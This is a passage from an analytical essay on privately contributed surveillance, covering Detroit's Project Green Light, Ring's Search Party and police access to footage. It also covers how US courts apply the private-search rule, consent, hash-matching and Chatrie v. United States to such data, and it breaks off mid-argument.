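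Windsor, the Canadian city across the river, subsidises cameras directly. In February 2026 its council approved $450,000 for Project Greenlight, under which the city pays the vendor, Security ONE, up to $5,000 per property for cameras, installation and lighting. Security ONE owns the equipment until the business completes a five-year service contract, during which the business pays monitoring and maintenance fees. Thomson (2026), in *51 cameras now installed as part of Project Greenlight in downtown Windsor*, reported that the programme had 30 approved locations and 51 working or newly installed cameras by late August.

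A business that turns down a subsidy is roughly where it was before, but Detroit's next incentive could leave businesses that declined worse off. In January 2017 the police chief, James Craig, announced that every emergency call from a member business would count as Priority One, even a call about shoplifting or property damage. Because police time is limited, giving priority to one shop's minor call delays someone else's.

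In late 2017, an angry customer began wrecking a petrol station that had not joined Project Green Light. Its manager, Sadek Kaid, called 911, then called again several minutes later to ask why no officers had come. Kaid said the dispatcher replied, "It's because you don't have the Green Light" (Detroit News, quoted in the legal blog Simple Justice, 2018).

Jawad, who had joined, similarly described the arrangement to Metro Times as "pay and we'll come or don't pay and we're not coming". Eric Williams, a lawyer studying the programme for the ACLU of Michigan, called it "pay to play in the worst possible way". Assistant Chief James White answered, in WXYZ's *Is Project Green Light making some Detroit businesses safer at a cost*, that life-threatening calls always came first and that the police received none of the fees. This did not address the complaint about ordinary calls, and White acknowledged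 that a member's call would go ahead of the same call from a non-member.

Bridge Magazine's *Detroit Police opt for safety over privacy, as facial recognition approved* gave average response times of 14 minutes for Green Light businesses and about 14½ minutes citywide. It is hard to tell how much time members gained, because the two averages may cover different mixes of calls. If the citywide figure is mostly for urgent calls, a member reporting a shoplifter got help about as fast as someone elsewhere reporting a violent crime.

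The agreement also does not mention faster police response, and neither does the City of Detroit's *Project Green Light FAQ*, although the FAQ states that dispatchers learn of a business's membership as soon as its cameras go live. One of the first operators to join told Metro Times that the benefit had disappeared: "Everybody has it and when you call the police they are overwhelmed". As more businesses join, priority helps each member less, but the shops that stay out fall further back in the queue, so the pressure on them to join grows.

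City leaders also considered making membership compulsory. Michigan Public's *Proposed Detroit ordinance would require late night businesses to have cameras* (2017) reported that Andre Spivey, a councilman, had proposed that year that businesses serving customers after 10 p.m. be required to join. In January 2018 Duggan said he thought the council had the votes to pass it. Jesus Hernandez, who had run a shop in Southwest Detroit for 20 years, told WXYZ that he couldn't afford the equipment and would close at 10 instead. Kasey Bazzi, who owned a beer and wine shop, had already paid for a system that has a remote guard watch at night and warn off intruders through loudspeakers. Members cannot link existing cameras to Green Light, so he would have had to buy a second set. The city's FAQ still says businesses apply to join.

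One way to tell encouragement from pressure is to ask whether people who refuse end up worse off than if the programme had never existed. Windsor's subsidy costs them only their share of the tax. Detroit's priority calls made non-members worse off, at least where officers were already slow to arrive. Craig's public appeal to owners to "be a good neighbor", quoted in FOX 2 Detroit's *Detroit Police want to make Greenlight cameras mandatory for businesses*, is harder to classify. A shop can ignore it without penalty, but may not want to disappoint the police it depends on.

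### Features that are on by default

A company can also enrol owners without offering them anything, by turning a feature on by default and letting them opt out. Ring did this with Search Party, which uses AI to search video from nearby outdoor cameras when someone reports a missing dog in the Ring app. The feature can also look for signs of wildfire. Ring says owners will get an alert if their camera finds a match and can then choose whether to share the pictures.

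Ring turned on Search Party for all its outdoor cameras, according to Popular Science's *How the Ring Search Party feature works*. It emailed owners that they could turn the feature off, which they have to do separately for each camera.

Ring's Search Party uses AI to search video from cameras that owners probably bought to watch a front door. Ring presumed the owners' consent to this new use, but it still asks them before showing a picture to a neighbour. Search Party does not send video to the police.

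Most people learned of the feature from a 30-second advertisement during the Super Bowl, the American football final, in February 2026. It showed cameras across a neighbourhood tracking a lost dog. Fortune reported that viewers on social media called it sinister, asked whether Ring could track people the same way and said they would turn the feature off. Some owners returned their cameras, according to BGR's *Why Are People Getting Rid Of Their Ring Doorbell Cameras?*. Senator Edward Markey wrote to Amazon's chief executive that the backlash had "confirmed public opposition to Ring's constant monitoring". The complaints and returns show that some people objected strongly, but not what share of owners did, and many owners may have been happy to help find lost dogs.

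Amazon had added a new use to people's devices before. In 2021 it remotely updated Echo speakers and Ring devices already in customers' homes to share part of their internet connection with nearby devices. Van Gend, Bertulfo and Gürses (2024), in *The PET Paradox*, found that the resulting network, Amazon Sidewalk, covers 90% of the US population. Amazon could hardly have built it so quickly if each household had needed to sign up first.

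### Votes that bind the losing side

In a homeowners' association, the board or a majority typically decides whether the whole development gets a license plate reader. A household that opposed the reader still pays for it through its fees and drives past it, and its only sure way to avoid both is to move.

Under the City of Detroit's *Corridor Agreement*, which is for groups of neighbouring properties, each owner signs individually. An owner who objects can therefore keep their own building out, though a neighbour's camera may still cover its front door.

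### When police go around the owner

Owners cannot always keep footage from the police, even if they turn off every sharing feature. The Marshall Project's *More Police Are Using Your Cameras for Video Evidence* recounts that Ring admitted in 2022 that it had given police audio and video from customers' doorbells at least 11 times without the customers' consent, citing emergencies.

Google also reserves the power to give police Nest camera footage without a warrant in an emergency, relying on an exception in federal law. Tom's Guide's *Ring and Nest let police view your video doorbell without your permission* noted that some competitors give police nothing without a warrant. Whether police can get an owner's footage without a warrant in an emergency therefore depends partly on the camera's brand.

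Ring's eleven emergency disclosures to police are few for one of the most popular camera brands in the United States. But no judge reviewed them first, so outsiders have only the word of Ring and the police that the emergencies were real. EFF (2024) was deeply sceptical that either could reliably decide what counts as an emergency.

Police served a warrant on Ring, rather than on Ohio homeowner Michael Larkin, and Ring told him it had to hand over footage from more than 20 cameras whether or not he agreed. This is easier to defend than an emergency disclosure, because a judge had approved the warrant and owners have never been able to veto one. But cloud storage allowed police to go to Ring for the footage. If the only recordings had been on a machine in Larkin's house, police would have had to go to him.

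Deleting a video may not keep it from the police. Ring says in its instructions for police that it will preserve information for up to 90 days after receiving a binding request, and for another 90 if it receives an extension.

In September 2026, Ring began to change what it can hand over to police. Gizmodo's *Ring Says Its New Encryption System Could Make It Harder for Police* described the new system, which the company calls Throw Away the Key Encryption, or TAKE. Ring keeps a copy of the key to each video for 24 hours in a sealed part of its cloud, so features such as video search can work, and then deletes it. After that, only the customer's devices hold the key. If the customer opens an older recording that needs processing in the cloud, the app sends Ring the key, and Ring deletes it afterwards.

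For customers with TAKE or the stricter end-to-end encryption, Ring says it can give police only "non-video information", such as basic subscriber details. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that Ring would also supply the encrypted video files, but police could not watch them without a key. In a case like Larkin's, police would probably have to go to the owner.

Amazon is introducing TAKE in phases, so not every customer has it yet, and says it will be the default worldwide only once the rollout is complete. Until a camera gets it, Ring can open that camera's stored video unless the owner has chosen end-to-end encryption. TAKE may also protect less in emergencies, because police will often want video from the past few hours, when Ring still has a copy of the key. Ring says it can use that copy only under limited conditions, to run the customer's features, but Amazon did not mention emergency requests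 in its announcement. Encryption also does not protect a clip that the owner has already sent to the police.

### The people in the picture

It would be unreasonable to require permission from everyone in a video, because a robber could then block footage of his own crime. A witness to a robbery can describe the robber to the police without asking him first, and giving them a clip is the same ordinary civic act. The contributor may also be the victim, who has a stronger claim than anyone to have the footage seen.

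The comparison with a witness fits a single clip much better than a live feed. A witness comes forward because something happened, while a Green Light camera lets police watch everyone who buys petrol, even when nobody has reported a crime. Williams pointed out to Metro Times that Detroit already required petrol stations to record video, which owners kept and gave to police on request. Police could therefore get evidence of a robbery without a live feed, though later.

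Green Light members do at least show the public that they take part. The light must be visible to passing drivers at all hours, and the signs carry the programme's logo, so a driver who knows what the logo means can buy petrol elsewhere.

Tenants have much less choice. The agreement also covers blocks of flats, and its standard terms require an indoor camera facing every regularly used entrance. A landlord can sign without any tenant's agreement, and police can then see when each tenant comes home. Most of the sheriff's live cameras were in Kent County's schools when the network launched, and pupils there cannot easily go elsewhere either.

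People have begun to sue over doorbells that recognise faces. A feature called Familiar Faces compares each visitor's face with faces the owner has saved. The software has to scan strangers' faces too, to determine that they don't match any of the saved ones. In September, Hawkins (2026) reported in *This Popular Video Doorbell Feature Is Leading To Lawsuits* that Ring and Google doorbells had recorded people for this feature without their consent.

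Most people who dislike being recorded probably never say so to the owner. *Broadening Privacy and Surveillance* (Wong, Valdez and colleagues, 2023) cites research by Tan and colleagues which found that many owners of home cameras had limited concern for other people's privacy, and that some of those other people were worried but uncomfortable about confronting the owner. Wong and colleagues also interviewed 14 users of smart home technology about imagined cameras used by parents, landlords and employers. The participants weighed privacy together with physical safety, property rights and fairness. Fourteen interviews cannot show how common any view is, and these concerned people who know the camera's owner, whereas a passer-by would have to approach a stranger to object.

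Opinions can also depend on how many cameras people have in mind. In January 2018 a Green Light camera recorded Renshon Owensby buying petrol in Detroit. "Honestly, I thank God for the cameras," she told Bridge Magazine. Owensby became less sure when the reporter asked about compulsory cameras at every business open at night, saying "I don't want to be on camera everywhere." She would have counted as a supporter in a survey about only the camera at one petrol station.

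Some people are on camera far more than others. The best-known measurement of this is *Surveilling Surveillance* (2021), which is now old. Sheng, Yao and Goel ran camera-detecting software on 1.6 million street view images from ten large American cities and six cities elsewhere, and had people check the results. In the American cities, cameras were more common in neighbourhoods with a higher share of non-white residents, even after adjusting for land use. The researchers counted any camera visible from the road, so the results don't show which ones police could use. The more recent totals for Atlanta and Kent County do count cameras that police know about or can open, but they aren't broken down by race or income.

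Even a breakdown by neighbourhood could mislead if it described only the contributors. Joining Green Light costs a business $4,000 to $6,000 if it buys its cameras, and an owner who can afford that may be much better off than the customers the cameras record. Williams worried in particular that immigrants in Southwest Detroit could come under extra scrutiny because the owner of their local grocery shop had decided to join.

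## When a private helper counts as the government

If a grocer's camera records a shopper who is later charged with a crime, the shopper can ask a judge to suppress the video, which means barring prosecutors from using it. Sobel's *End-Running Warrants*, a 2023 article about agencies that buy location data, separates two things such a defendant has to show. The government must have done the searching, and the search must have invaded privacy that the defendant could reasonably expect. Lawyers call the first requirement state action, meaning conduct attributable to the government.

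A defendant challenging volunteered footage must first show that the grocer acted for the government. The challenge often fails here, because the grocer bought the camera, aimed it and kept the recording. A defendant who meets this requirement must still persuade the judge that a shopper expected privacy in front of other customers.

### The private search rule

The Supreme Court laid down the basic rule in *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921). A company had dismissed a manager, McDowell, and people acting for it forced open his safe and desk and took his papers. Some of the papers reached the Department of Justice, which wanted to use them to prosecute him. The Court let the department keep them because no official had taken part in the break-in. McDowell could sue the people who took the papers, but he had no Fourth Amendment claim against the government. The rule easily covers a householder who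 hands over a doorbell clip, because no break-in was needed to get it.

The harder question is what police may do with an item once they have it. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), a shipment of films went to the wrong recipient, who read the explicit descriptions on the boxes, held a film up to the light but could make out little, and called the FBI. Agents then watched the films on a projector without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that this was a search, though no opinion won a majority. By watching the films, the agents saw content that the recipient knew only from the boxes.

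*United States v. Jacobsen* (1984) reached the opposite result. Employees of the parcel company Federal Express opened a damaged package and found a tube containing bags of white powder. They called the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), whose agent took the bags out and re-examined them. The Court held that this was not a search, since there was "a virtual certainty that nothing else of significance was in the package". Police may therefore repeat a private search, but they need a warrant or some other authority to go beyond it.

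The DEA agent also tested a trace of the powder chemically, which the parcel staff had not done. The Court accepted that the test went further than the private search, but allowed it because the result could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine, and nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in that.

Lower courts have since had to decide how much the private person must have looked at. A federal appeals court's rulings bind only the federal trial courts in its region, called a circuit. The Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Brillhart* (2026) describes two of that court's earlier cases. In one, agents could open the other 12 boxes on a shrink-wrapped pallet because a private search had opened one. In the other, an agent could study a video more closely than the private person who had watched it, but could not open a second video that they had never played. The court concluded that the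 limit has more to do with the "breadth" of the private search than its "depth".

Those two cases suggest different answers when a shopkeeper watches ten minutes of a recording and gives police the whole day. Officers may watch all of it if the day's video is like the pallet, but not if each hour is like a separate video. Police rarely have to argue about this, because the shopkeeper owns the recording and can consent to their watching it.

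### When a helper becomes an agent

The private search rule does not protect the police if the private party was acting as their instrument or agent. *Coolidge v. New Hampshire* (1971) shows how much contact between the police and a private party the courts will tolerate. Two officers investigating a murder visited the suspect's wife and asked whether he owned any guns. She fetched them and offered them to the officers, along with some of his clothes. The Supreme Court held that she had not acted for the state. Police who receive evidence this way need not "avert their eyes", a phrase from *Coolidge* that the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Lowers* (2026) repeats.

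*Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) shows how government involvement can make a private search count as a government one. Federal rules required railways to test workers for drugs and alcohol after serious accidents, and permitted tests in some other situations. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment applied even to the optional tests, because the government had overridden conflicting state laws and union agreements, claimed a right to receive the results, and forbidden workers to refuse. The Court went on to find the tests reasonable. Whether a private search counts as the government's depends on "the degree of the Government's participation", according to the passage quoted in *Is Non-Governmental AI Searching a Private Search?*, an article from the police-training publisher Lexipol.

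Many appeals courts break that down into two factors: whether the government knew of the search and encouraged or went along with it, and whether the private party meant to help the police or serve its own ends. The hope of a reward can decide the second factor. In *United States v. Walther* (1981), which is unrelated to the similarly named film case, an airline employee opened a passenger's luggage hoping for payment from the DEA, which had paid him for tips before. The appeals court treated him as a government agent.

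The government's knowledge of a private search does little by itself to make the searcher part of the government. In *United States v. Blocker* (2026), the Seventh Circuit noted that Federal Express routinely reports drugs to the DEA, yet courts routinely treat its searches as private. Dropbox, the file storage company in that case, had promised to report child sexual abuse images to a national clearing house and received detection software in return. The court doubted that this made Dropbox part of the government, because the company had its own reason to search, as customers might leave a service known for such material.

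Because the test depends partly on the helper's motive, camera programmes are difficult to challenge. Almost every contributor has a private reason to want a safe shop or street, and the police can point to that reason even if they also supplied the equipment and the sign and encouraged the contributor to take part. A challenge is strongest when the helper would have had no reason to search without the police, and few shopkeepers are in that position.

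### Who can consent

Police do not need a warrant if someone with authority over a place or thing freely agrees to the search. In *United States v. Matlock* (1974), officers arrested a man in his front yard and then asked a woman who shared his bedroom whether they could search it. She agreed, and they found nearly $5,000 in cash. The Supreme Court held that anyone with "common authority" over a place could consent, meaning anyone who shares its use and has access to it or control over it for most purposes. This authority depends more on shared use than on ownership, because people who live together accept the risk that one of them will let somebody in.

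In a shared house, either spouse can therefore usually give police the recordings from the family doorbell. The Court later held, in *Georgia v. Randolph* (2006), that an occupant who is at the door and objects can keep police out of a shared home even if the other occupant consents. A recorded passer-by has no such veto over the footage, because he has no access to the recordings or control over them. Courts also treat Fourth Amendment rights as personal. As the Fourth Circuit noted, a defendant can normally challenge a search only if he has his own privacy interest in what was searched, so he normally cannot challenge a search of the grocer's hard drive.

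But a contributor cannot waive someone else's privacy rights. A landlord cannot let police search a tenant's flat without a warrant, and hotel guests keep their rights even though housekeeping has a key. A Detroit landlord who joins Project Green Light can probably offer police the view of an entrance hall. If the camera also shows the inside of a flat through an open door, the landlord's consent should not be enough to let police watch what happens there.

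Courts disagree about whether customers consent in advance to a search when they accept a company's terms of service. In Blocker, the Seventh Circuit held that they can. Dropbox's terms allowed it to examine files for illegal use and to disclose information for listed purposes. The court compared this with telling an officer "You may search my house", which is consent whether or not the officer then searches. The Fourth Circuit held in Lowers that a user who knows Google may scan his files does not therefore expect the government to have the same access.

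The Google policy quoted in Lowers warned that the company might analyse content to detect abuse, while Dropbox's terms also said when it could pass information to others. This difference narrows the conflict a little, though the Seventh Circuit treated the approaches as incompatible. In October 2026, Blocker's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to settle the matter. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Fidell, Hardwicke and colleagues (2026) relied on the Court's June 2026 ruling in *Chatrie v. United States* that police carried out a search when they obtained a man's phone location data from Google.

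This matters to a camera's owner, whose footage the camera company might release without asking them, and to anyone who types something incriminating into a chatbot. It does not affect a passer-by, who never accepted the company's terms.

### Messages that software checks first

American courts have tested these rules most thoroughly in prosecutions over child sexual abuse images, where private software examines far more material than police could. Google sent 547,875 reports in 2020, according to the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Johnson* (2026).

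The process usually starts when a trained reviewer at the company looks at an image and classifies it as abuse. Software then calculates the file's hash value, a short string of characters that works as a digital fingerprint. The company stores the hash and compares it with the hashes of files that other customers upload. If one matches, the company reports the new file to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearing house, which forwards it to the police. Often nobody has opened the new file before it reaches an officer.

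Courts have mostly treated the company as a private searcher. Federal law requires firms to report abuse images they know of, but explicitly does not require them to look for any. In February 2026 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Google was acting privately when it scanned a man's account, Courthouse News reported. The Project for Privacy & Surveillance Accountability (2026), a campaign group, argued in a brief to the US Supreme Court in another Wisconsin case that the government should not get around the Fourth Amendment by coercing private searches. The reporting duty is weak evidence of coercion, because a firm that doesn't scan its customers' files has much less to report. A law that required scanning would look much more like Skinner.

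NCMEC is a closer call. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched one of four attachments to an email, and NCMEC opened the email and all four. The Tenth Circuit, in an opinion by now-Justice Neil Gorsuch, held that NCMEC counted as part of the government and had looked at private material that AOL had not examined. NCMEC has a federal charter, public funding and an official role in handling these reports. The Fifth Circuit disagreed about its status in 2021. Being a non-profit therefore does not settle whether the Constitution binds an organization, although few camera operators have a comparable position in federal law.

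Courts divide most sharply over whether a software match allows police to open a file that no human has viewed. The Ninth Circuit held that it does not in *United States v. Wilson* (2021), where a San Diego officer was the first person to look at a man's email attachments. The Second Circuit agreed in *United States v. Maher* (2024), as did the Fourth Circuit in *Lowers* (March 2026). In *Lowers*, Google's software had flagged 156 files and its staff had opened 31, and a detective opened at least three of the others without a warrant.

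These courts treat an unopened file like a sealed envelope. Police need a warrant to open it, however good their reason to suspect what is inside. The courts compare the hash to the labels on the film boxes in Walter, which indicated to the FBI what the films contained but did not show them. They also reason that this customer kept whatever privacy he had in his own copy when Google's reviewer looked at another customer's.

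The Eleventh Circuit joined the Fifth and Sixth Circuits on the other side in July 2026. It objected that a hash is calculated from the ones and zeros that make up the picture, so it identifies the contents in a way a label cannot. A Google employee had already classified an identical file. The court cited an estimate that two different files have a one in 9.2 quintillion chance of sharing a hash, and concluded that an officer who opened the file would learn nothing important that Google had not found.

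The Wisconsin Supreme Court had reached a similar result in January in *State v. Gasper*, which concerned a 16-second video that Snapchat's software had flagged. According to the opinion published by FindLaw, a state employee was the first person to watch the video. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly awaited decision SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026) explains that five of the seven justices relied on the private search rule and that all seven would have upheld the result. Gasper appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court, and the docket in *Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026) shows that the justices were due to consider at their 28 September conference whether to take the case.

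The courts disagreed partly because they had different evidence. In Brillhart, witnesses testified that two files with the same hash are the same file, and nobody contradicted them. In Lowers, prosecutors had declined a hearing, and the only evidence about Google's system was a statement that it could find "exact or very similar" images. If the system also matches similar images, a match cannot give the virtual certainty that Jacobsen requires unless someone can show how similar the images have to be.

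That problem was unavoidable in the Johnson case, which the D.C. Circuit decided at the end of July. Google's video tool reports a match if any part of a known video appears, even if modified. The court said it knew of no other court that had held an inexact match to be enough, and declined to be the first. It assumed that the detective had needed a warrant and upheld the conviction on other grounds. The detective had applied for a warrant after opening three or four files. The magistrate judge found enough reason to issue one but refused because he thought the detective didn't need it.

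Defendants who win the constitutional argument may still go to prison. Wilson got his conviction overturned, but Lowers lost because the detective's search was too remotely connected to the evidence that convicted him, and Maher lost because the police had acted in good faith. Courts can exclude evidence to deter police misconduct, so they are reluctant to do it when officers had reason to think they were following the law.

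### Where the six routes probably fall

The cases above concern parcels, bedrooms and email, so applying them to shared cameras takes some inference.

A camera owner who joins a police registry probably remains a private party. The police have a list of addresses, and the owner bought the camera before joining or for reasons unconnected with the list. Police encourage the owner more when they request footage, but they usually ask for video that already exists. This is close to Coolidge, where officers asked about guns and the suspect's wife chose to fetch them. An owner who searches old doorbell recordings for a "blue sedan" at a detective's request is searching recordings they are entitled to view. The answer could change if the detective asked the owner to turn the camera towards a neighbour's bedroom and leave it recording for a month. Police would then have started the surveillance, and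 the owner might have no reason of their own to carry it out.

With live feed integration, the officer watching in the control room is part of the government, so a court does not need the agency test for the viewing itself. Police rely on the owner's consent to use the camera. A recorded person has to show that watching the place invaded a reasonable expectation of privacy, which will be difficult on an ordinary pavement.

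The agency test can still matter for the recording. The argument that camera owners act as government agents is stronger for Project Green Light than for most programmes, because Detroit officials dictate how members set up their cameras and promised to prioritise their calls. Compulsory membership would have brought the programme even closer to Skinner, but membership was voluntary, and owners wanted cameras for their own protection.

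Some contributors to live feeds are government bodies, such as the public school districts in Kent County. The Supreme Court held in *New Jersey v. T.L.O.* (1985) that the Fourth Amendment applies to searches by public school staff, though with looser standards than for police. A public school district therefore cannot rely on the private search rule when it shares its cameras, even if the sheriff calls it a voluntary partner.

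In a shared search network, collecting plate sightings and searching the database are separate acts. A homeowners' association that puts a plate reader at its gate for its own security is probably acting privately. Flock says its private customers own their data and decide whether police can use it, according to Biometric Update. But a police officer who searches the database is acting for the government. Whether that search needs a warrant depends on what people can expect to stay private in a large collection of sightings, so deciding that the association acted privately does not answer the question.

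The question is harder when an association's plate reader checks every car against a police hot list, because the reader is then doing a police task with police data. The association may still say it wants to keep stolen cars off its streets. But it has no evident interest of its own in finding, for example, a witness whom a distant department wants to question, so the case for treating a search for that witness as the government's is stronger.

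Privately run networks are the most uncertain case. A business district that records its own shopfronts and reports a burglary is in much the same position as Federal Express. A non-profit that exists to help police catch suspects has a weaker claim to a private motive, since it would be hard to separate its aims from theirs. Many courts would answer that citizens can care about crime without becoming part of the government. The operator's position becomes much weaker if officers send it photographs and ask it to look out for the people in them, because the police have then chosen the target and the network is carrying out their search.

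The decided cases come closest to covering disclosure that a company initiates. A company that searches its own service for its own reasons remains a private party, even when it has a duty to report what it finds. But the message-scanning cases suggest that how much the company's staff read also matters. Suppose a reviewer at an AI company reads four pages of a user's conversation, concludes that an attack is imminent, and sends police the user's entire history. Officers who read those four pages repeat a private search. If they also read two years of conversations that nobody at the company opened, they go beyond that search, as NCMEC did in Ackerman when it opened the three unmatched attachments. The terms of service might authorise the additional search in the Seventh Circuit, and an emergency might excuse it anywhere.

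When police ask a company for data, the company may still have a motive of its own, though a less clear one. In Blocker, the Seventh Circuit relied on an earlier case in which T-Mobile gave investigators phone location data after an armed robbery at one of its own shops. The court upheld this on the basis of the customer's contract. Ring has no similar stake when police ask for a customer's doorbell video after a crime unrelated to the company, so it looks more like an instrument of the police. The customer also has a better claim than a passer-by because the account and recordings are the customer's own.

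### Face matching on volunteered video

Suppose a grocer watches a clip of a man in a grey coat taking a wallet and gives it to the police. An officer runs the man's face through matching software and gets a name, which the grocer could not have supplied. None of the message-scanning cases decided whether running the match goes beyond what the contributor saw. In those cases a company ran the software before the police looked, whereas here the grocer looks first and the police run the software.

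There is a good argument that the police have done nothing new, because they have only studied the grocer's clip more closely than the grocer did. The Eleventh Circuit allows officers to be more thorough than the private party if they keep to the same material. An officer who recognised the man from an earlier arrest could have identified him without a warrant, and software does the same thing faster. The Supreme Court also remarked in *United States v. Dionisio* (1973), a case about voice samples, that nobody can reasonably expect to keep their face secret from the world. Since the grocer owns the clip and agreed to share it, police may not need the private search rule at all.

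The opposite argument focuses on what the police learn. In Walter, the FBI had the same reels as the mistaken recipient, but projecting them was still a search because it revealed what the recipient had been unable to see. Matching software similarly gives the police an unknown person's name, which leads to an address and perhaps a criminal record. The chemical test in Jacobsen also went beyond the private search, but the Court allowed it because the test could show only whether a powder was illegal. That reasoning does not cover a face match, which identifies innocent people as readily as guilty ones.

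Accuracy is a problem for the police as well. Some courts accept hash matches because matching files are almost certainly identical, but a face match is only a judgement of similarity. The D.C. Circuit would not extend the private search rule even to slightly altered copies of a known video, which are much easier to match than two photographs of a face.

This second argument has a gap, however, because the man in the grey coat has no obvious privacy interest in the grocer's clip. The defendants in the message cases had such an interest in their own accounts, as the defendant in Walter did in his films. The man would have to persuade a court that identifying him is itself a search, whoever owns the picture. That argument seems unlikely to succeed for one clip of one theft. It has better prospects when police match every face on a standing feed, because nobody at the shop has watched most of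 that video and the people in it have given no reason for suspicion. Biometric Update suggests that a court would look at how completely a network reconstructed someone's movements, and a single clip hardly reconstructs them at all.

A stricter rule might also discourage people from helping. If police could search no further than the contributor already had, a shopkeeper would have to sit through hours of video before handing it over, and a woman whose former partner had broken into her home might have to watch the recording of the break-in. The Eleventh Circuit made a related point when it refused to require detailed reports from companies. It reasoned that such a requirement would make the legality of a police search depend on how well the private party had investigated.

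This is a strong objection to making contributors examine their footage first, but a narrower rule would avoid it. The grocer could hand over the clip as before and police could watch it, but they would need a judge's permission to run the face search. The contributor would have nothing extra to do. Judges would often agree, since a clip of a theft is evidence that identifying the thief will help to solve it. The Second Circuit took a similar view of hash matches. In a passage quoted in Techdirt's *2nd Circuit Appeals Court Says Gmail Terms Of Service Don’t Negate 4th*, it said that Google's match may well have justified a warrant to open the file.

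A company's tip does not always justify a search by itself. Law.co's *United States v. Peter J. Braun* (2026) reproduces an appeals court ruling from August about a home that police searched after reports from Microsoft and Google. The court presumed that an agent had viewed the images unlawfully and disregarded that viewing. It still upheld the warrant, based on the companies' reliability, a suggestive file name and an earlier report about the suspect. The government conceded that the companies' reports alone would not have justified searching the house. Private help was still useful where police needed a warrant, but they had to add some investigation of their own.

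Such a rule would mainly restrict continuous scanning. An officer can explain to a judge why police want to identify one man in one clip, but could not give a reason for suspecting each of the thousands of people who pass a linked camera in a day. Requiring individual suspicion would therefore effectively stop police from checking all of them against a watchlist. The rule's supporters will see this as its purpose, while people who think live face matching prevents serious crime will see it as the rule's main defect.

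Police might also respond by leaving the matching to contributors. If a shop's own system identified the man in the grey coat before the grocer called, the private search rule would probably let officers use the name without a warrant. A defendant would then have to prove that the police had encouraged the shop to install the software or supplied the faces it searched for.

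## Whether pooled and purchased data needs a warrant

When an officer types a plate number into a shared search network or opens a shop's live feed, the government is doing the looking. The recorded person must then meet the second requirement by showing that the police invaded privacy people can reasonably expect. This test comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which the Supreme Court held that FBI agents conducted a search when they attached a listening device to the outside of a public phone booth, even though they never went inside. Courts now ask whether the person tried to keep something private and whether society accepts that expectation as reasonable.

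If a court decides that no search took place, the Fourth Amendment does not require the government to have a warrant or any reason for looking.

### Two rules that usually favour the police

Under the public exposure rule, people cannot expect privacy in what they show to anyone who looks. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers used a hidden radio beeper to help follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because a driver on a public road reveals his route to everyone he passes.

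Under the third-party doctrine, people lose constitutional privacy in information they voluntarily give to someone else. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court let the government obtain a man's cheques and deposit slips from his bank without a warrant, reasoning that he had taken the risk that the bank would pass them on. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a man dialled, because he had conveyed them to the telephone company.

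The third-party doctrine can apply to a camera owner who stores video with Ring, or to someone who confides in a chatbot. It fits poorly when a doorbell camera films a passer-by, who gave no information to anyone and may not know the camera exists. The police then have to rely mostly on the public exposure rule, so a court decision that weakens only the third-party doctrine helps a company's customers more than it helps passers-by.

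### From one trip to a month of trips

The main challenge to the public exposure rule is that aggregated observations reveal more than any single one. A neighbour who sees a woman enter a clinic learns one fact about her. Someone with a record of all her trips for a month also learns where she works and worships, whom she visits and where she sleeps. Each trip took place in public, but until recently hardly anyone could have watched them all.

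Five justices accepted a version of this argument in *United States v. Jones* (2012), in which police had tracked a man's car for 28 days with a GPS device. The Court ruled on the narrower ground that the police had trespassed by attaching the device to the car. But Justice Samuel Alito, in an opinion for four justices, wrote that people had never expected the police to record every movement of a car for weeks, since in practice they couldn't. Justice Sonia Sotomayor went further, writing that even short-term tracking could reveal a lot.

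In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court applied this reasoning to records that a company held. Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained a suspect's phone location records from his network providers, which had logged his position about 101 times a day. The Court held, by 5 votes to 4, that obtaining seven days of these records was a search. It refused to apply the third-party doctrine because the records revealed so much and because people do not really choose to share them, since taking part in modern life requires a phone. The records also covered past movements, so police could trace where a person had been before they suspected him.

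Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in *Carpenter* that the ruling did not call into question "conventional surveillance techniques and tools, such as security cameras". Police can cite that sentence in almost any dispute over contributed video.

The Fourth Circuit nevertheless applied *Carpenter* to aerial cameras in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). A philanthropic fund had paid a private contractor to fly planes over Baltimore for the police. The planes photographed about 90% of the city for up to 12 hours a day, and the contractor kept the pictures for at least 45 days. Each person appeared as a single pixel, too small to show a face, but analysts could follow a pixel from a crime scene back to a house and compare its route with data from street cameras and plate readers. The court held, by 8 votes to 7, that police access to these recordings was a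 search, even though the system could not track people at night.

The Baltimore case is the closest appeals court precedent for pooled private cameras. But it involved surveillance by plane, which can film nearly every street at once, while contributed cameras leave gaps.

### *Chatrie v. United States*

In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court extended *Carpenter* to a much smaller amount of data. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, at gunpoint. Witnesses and video indicated that he had come from the corner of a neighbouring church, apparently talking on a phone. After more than three weeks without a suspect, the police obtained a geofence warrant, which ordered Google to find the phones that had been near the scene.

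Google could do this because of Location History, an optional service that more than 500 million people had turned on. It recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres, and could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on. Google first gave police anonymous records of 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. Police picked nine, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, inside and outside that radius. Police then chose three, and Google named them. One was Okello Chatrie, who had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery and headed towards a residential district straight afterwards.

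Six justices concluded that the police had carried out a search, and three dissented. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five of the six.

The government argued that Chatrie had forfeited protection by switching on a feature he did not need. Kagan answered that Google had repeatedly prompted users to switch it on and had warned Android owners that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. The prompt did not mention how often Google would record users or that it might give the records to the government. She also thought the government misunderstood smartphones. Sending an email or saving a photograph also takes a deliberate step, so a rule that removed protection whenever someone took such a step would leave most of what people do with a phone unprotected.

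The government's other argument was that two hours of data was too little to count. Kagan gave three main answers:

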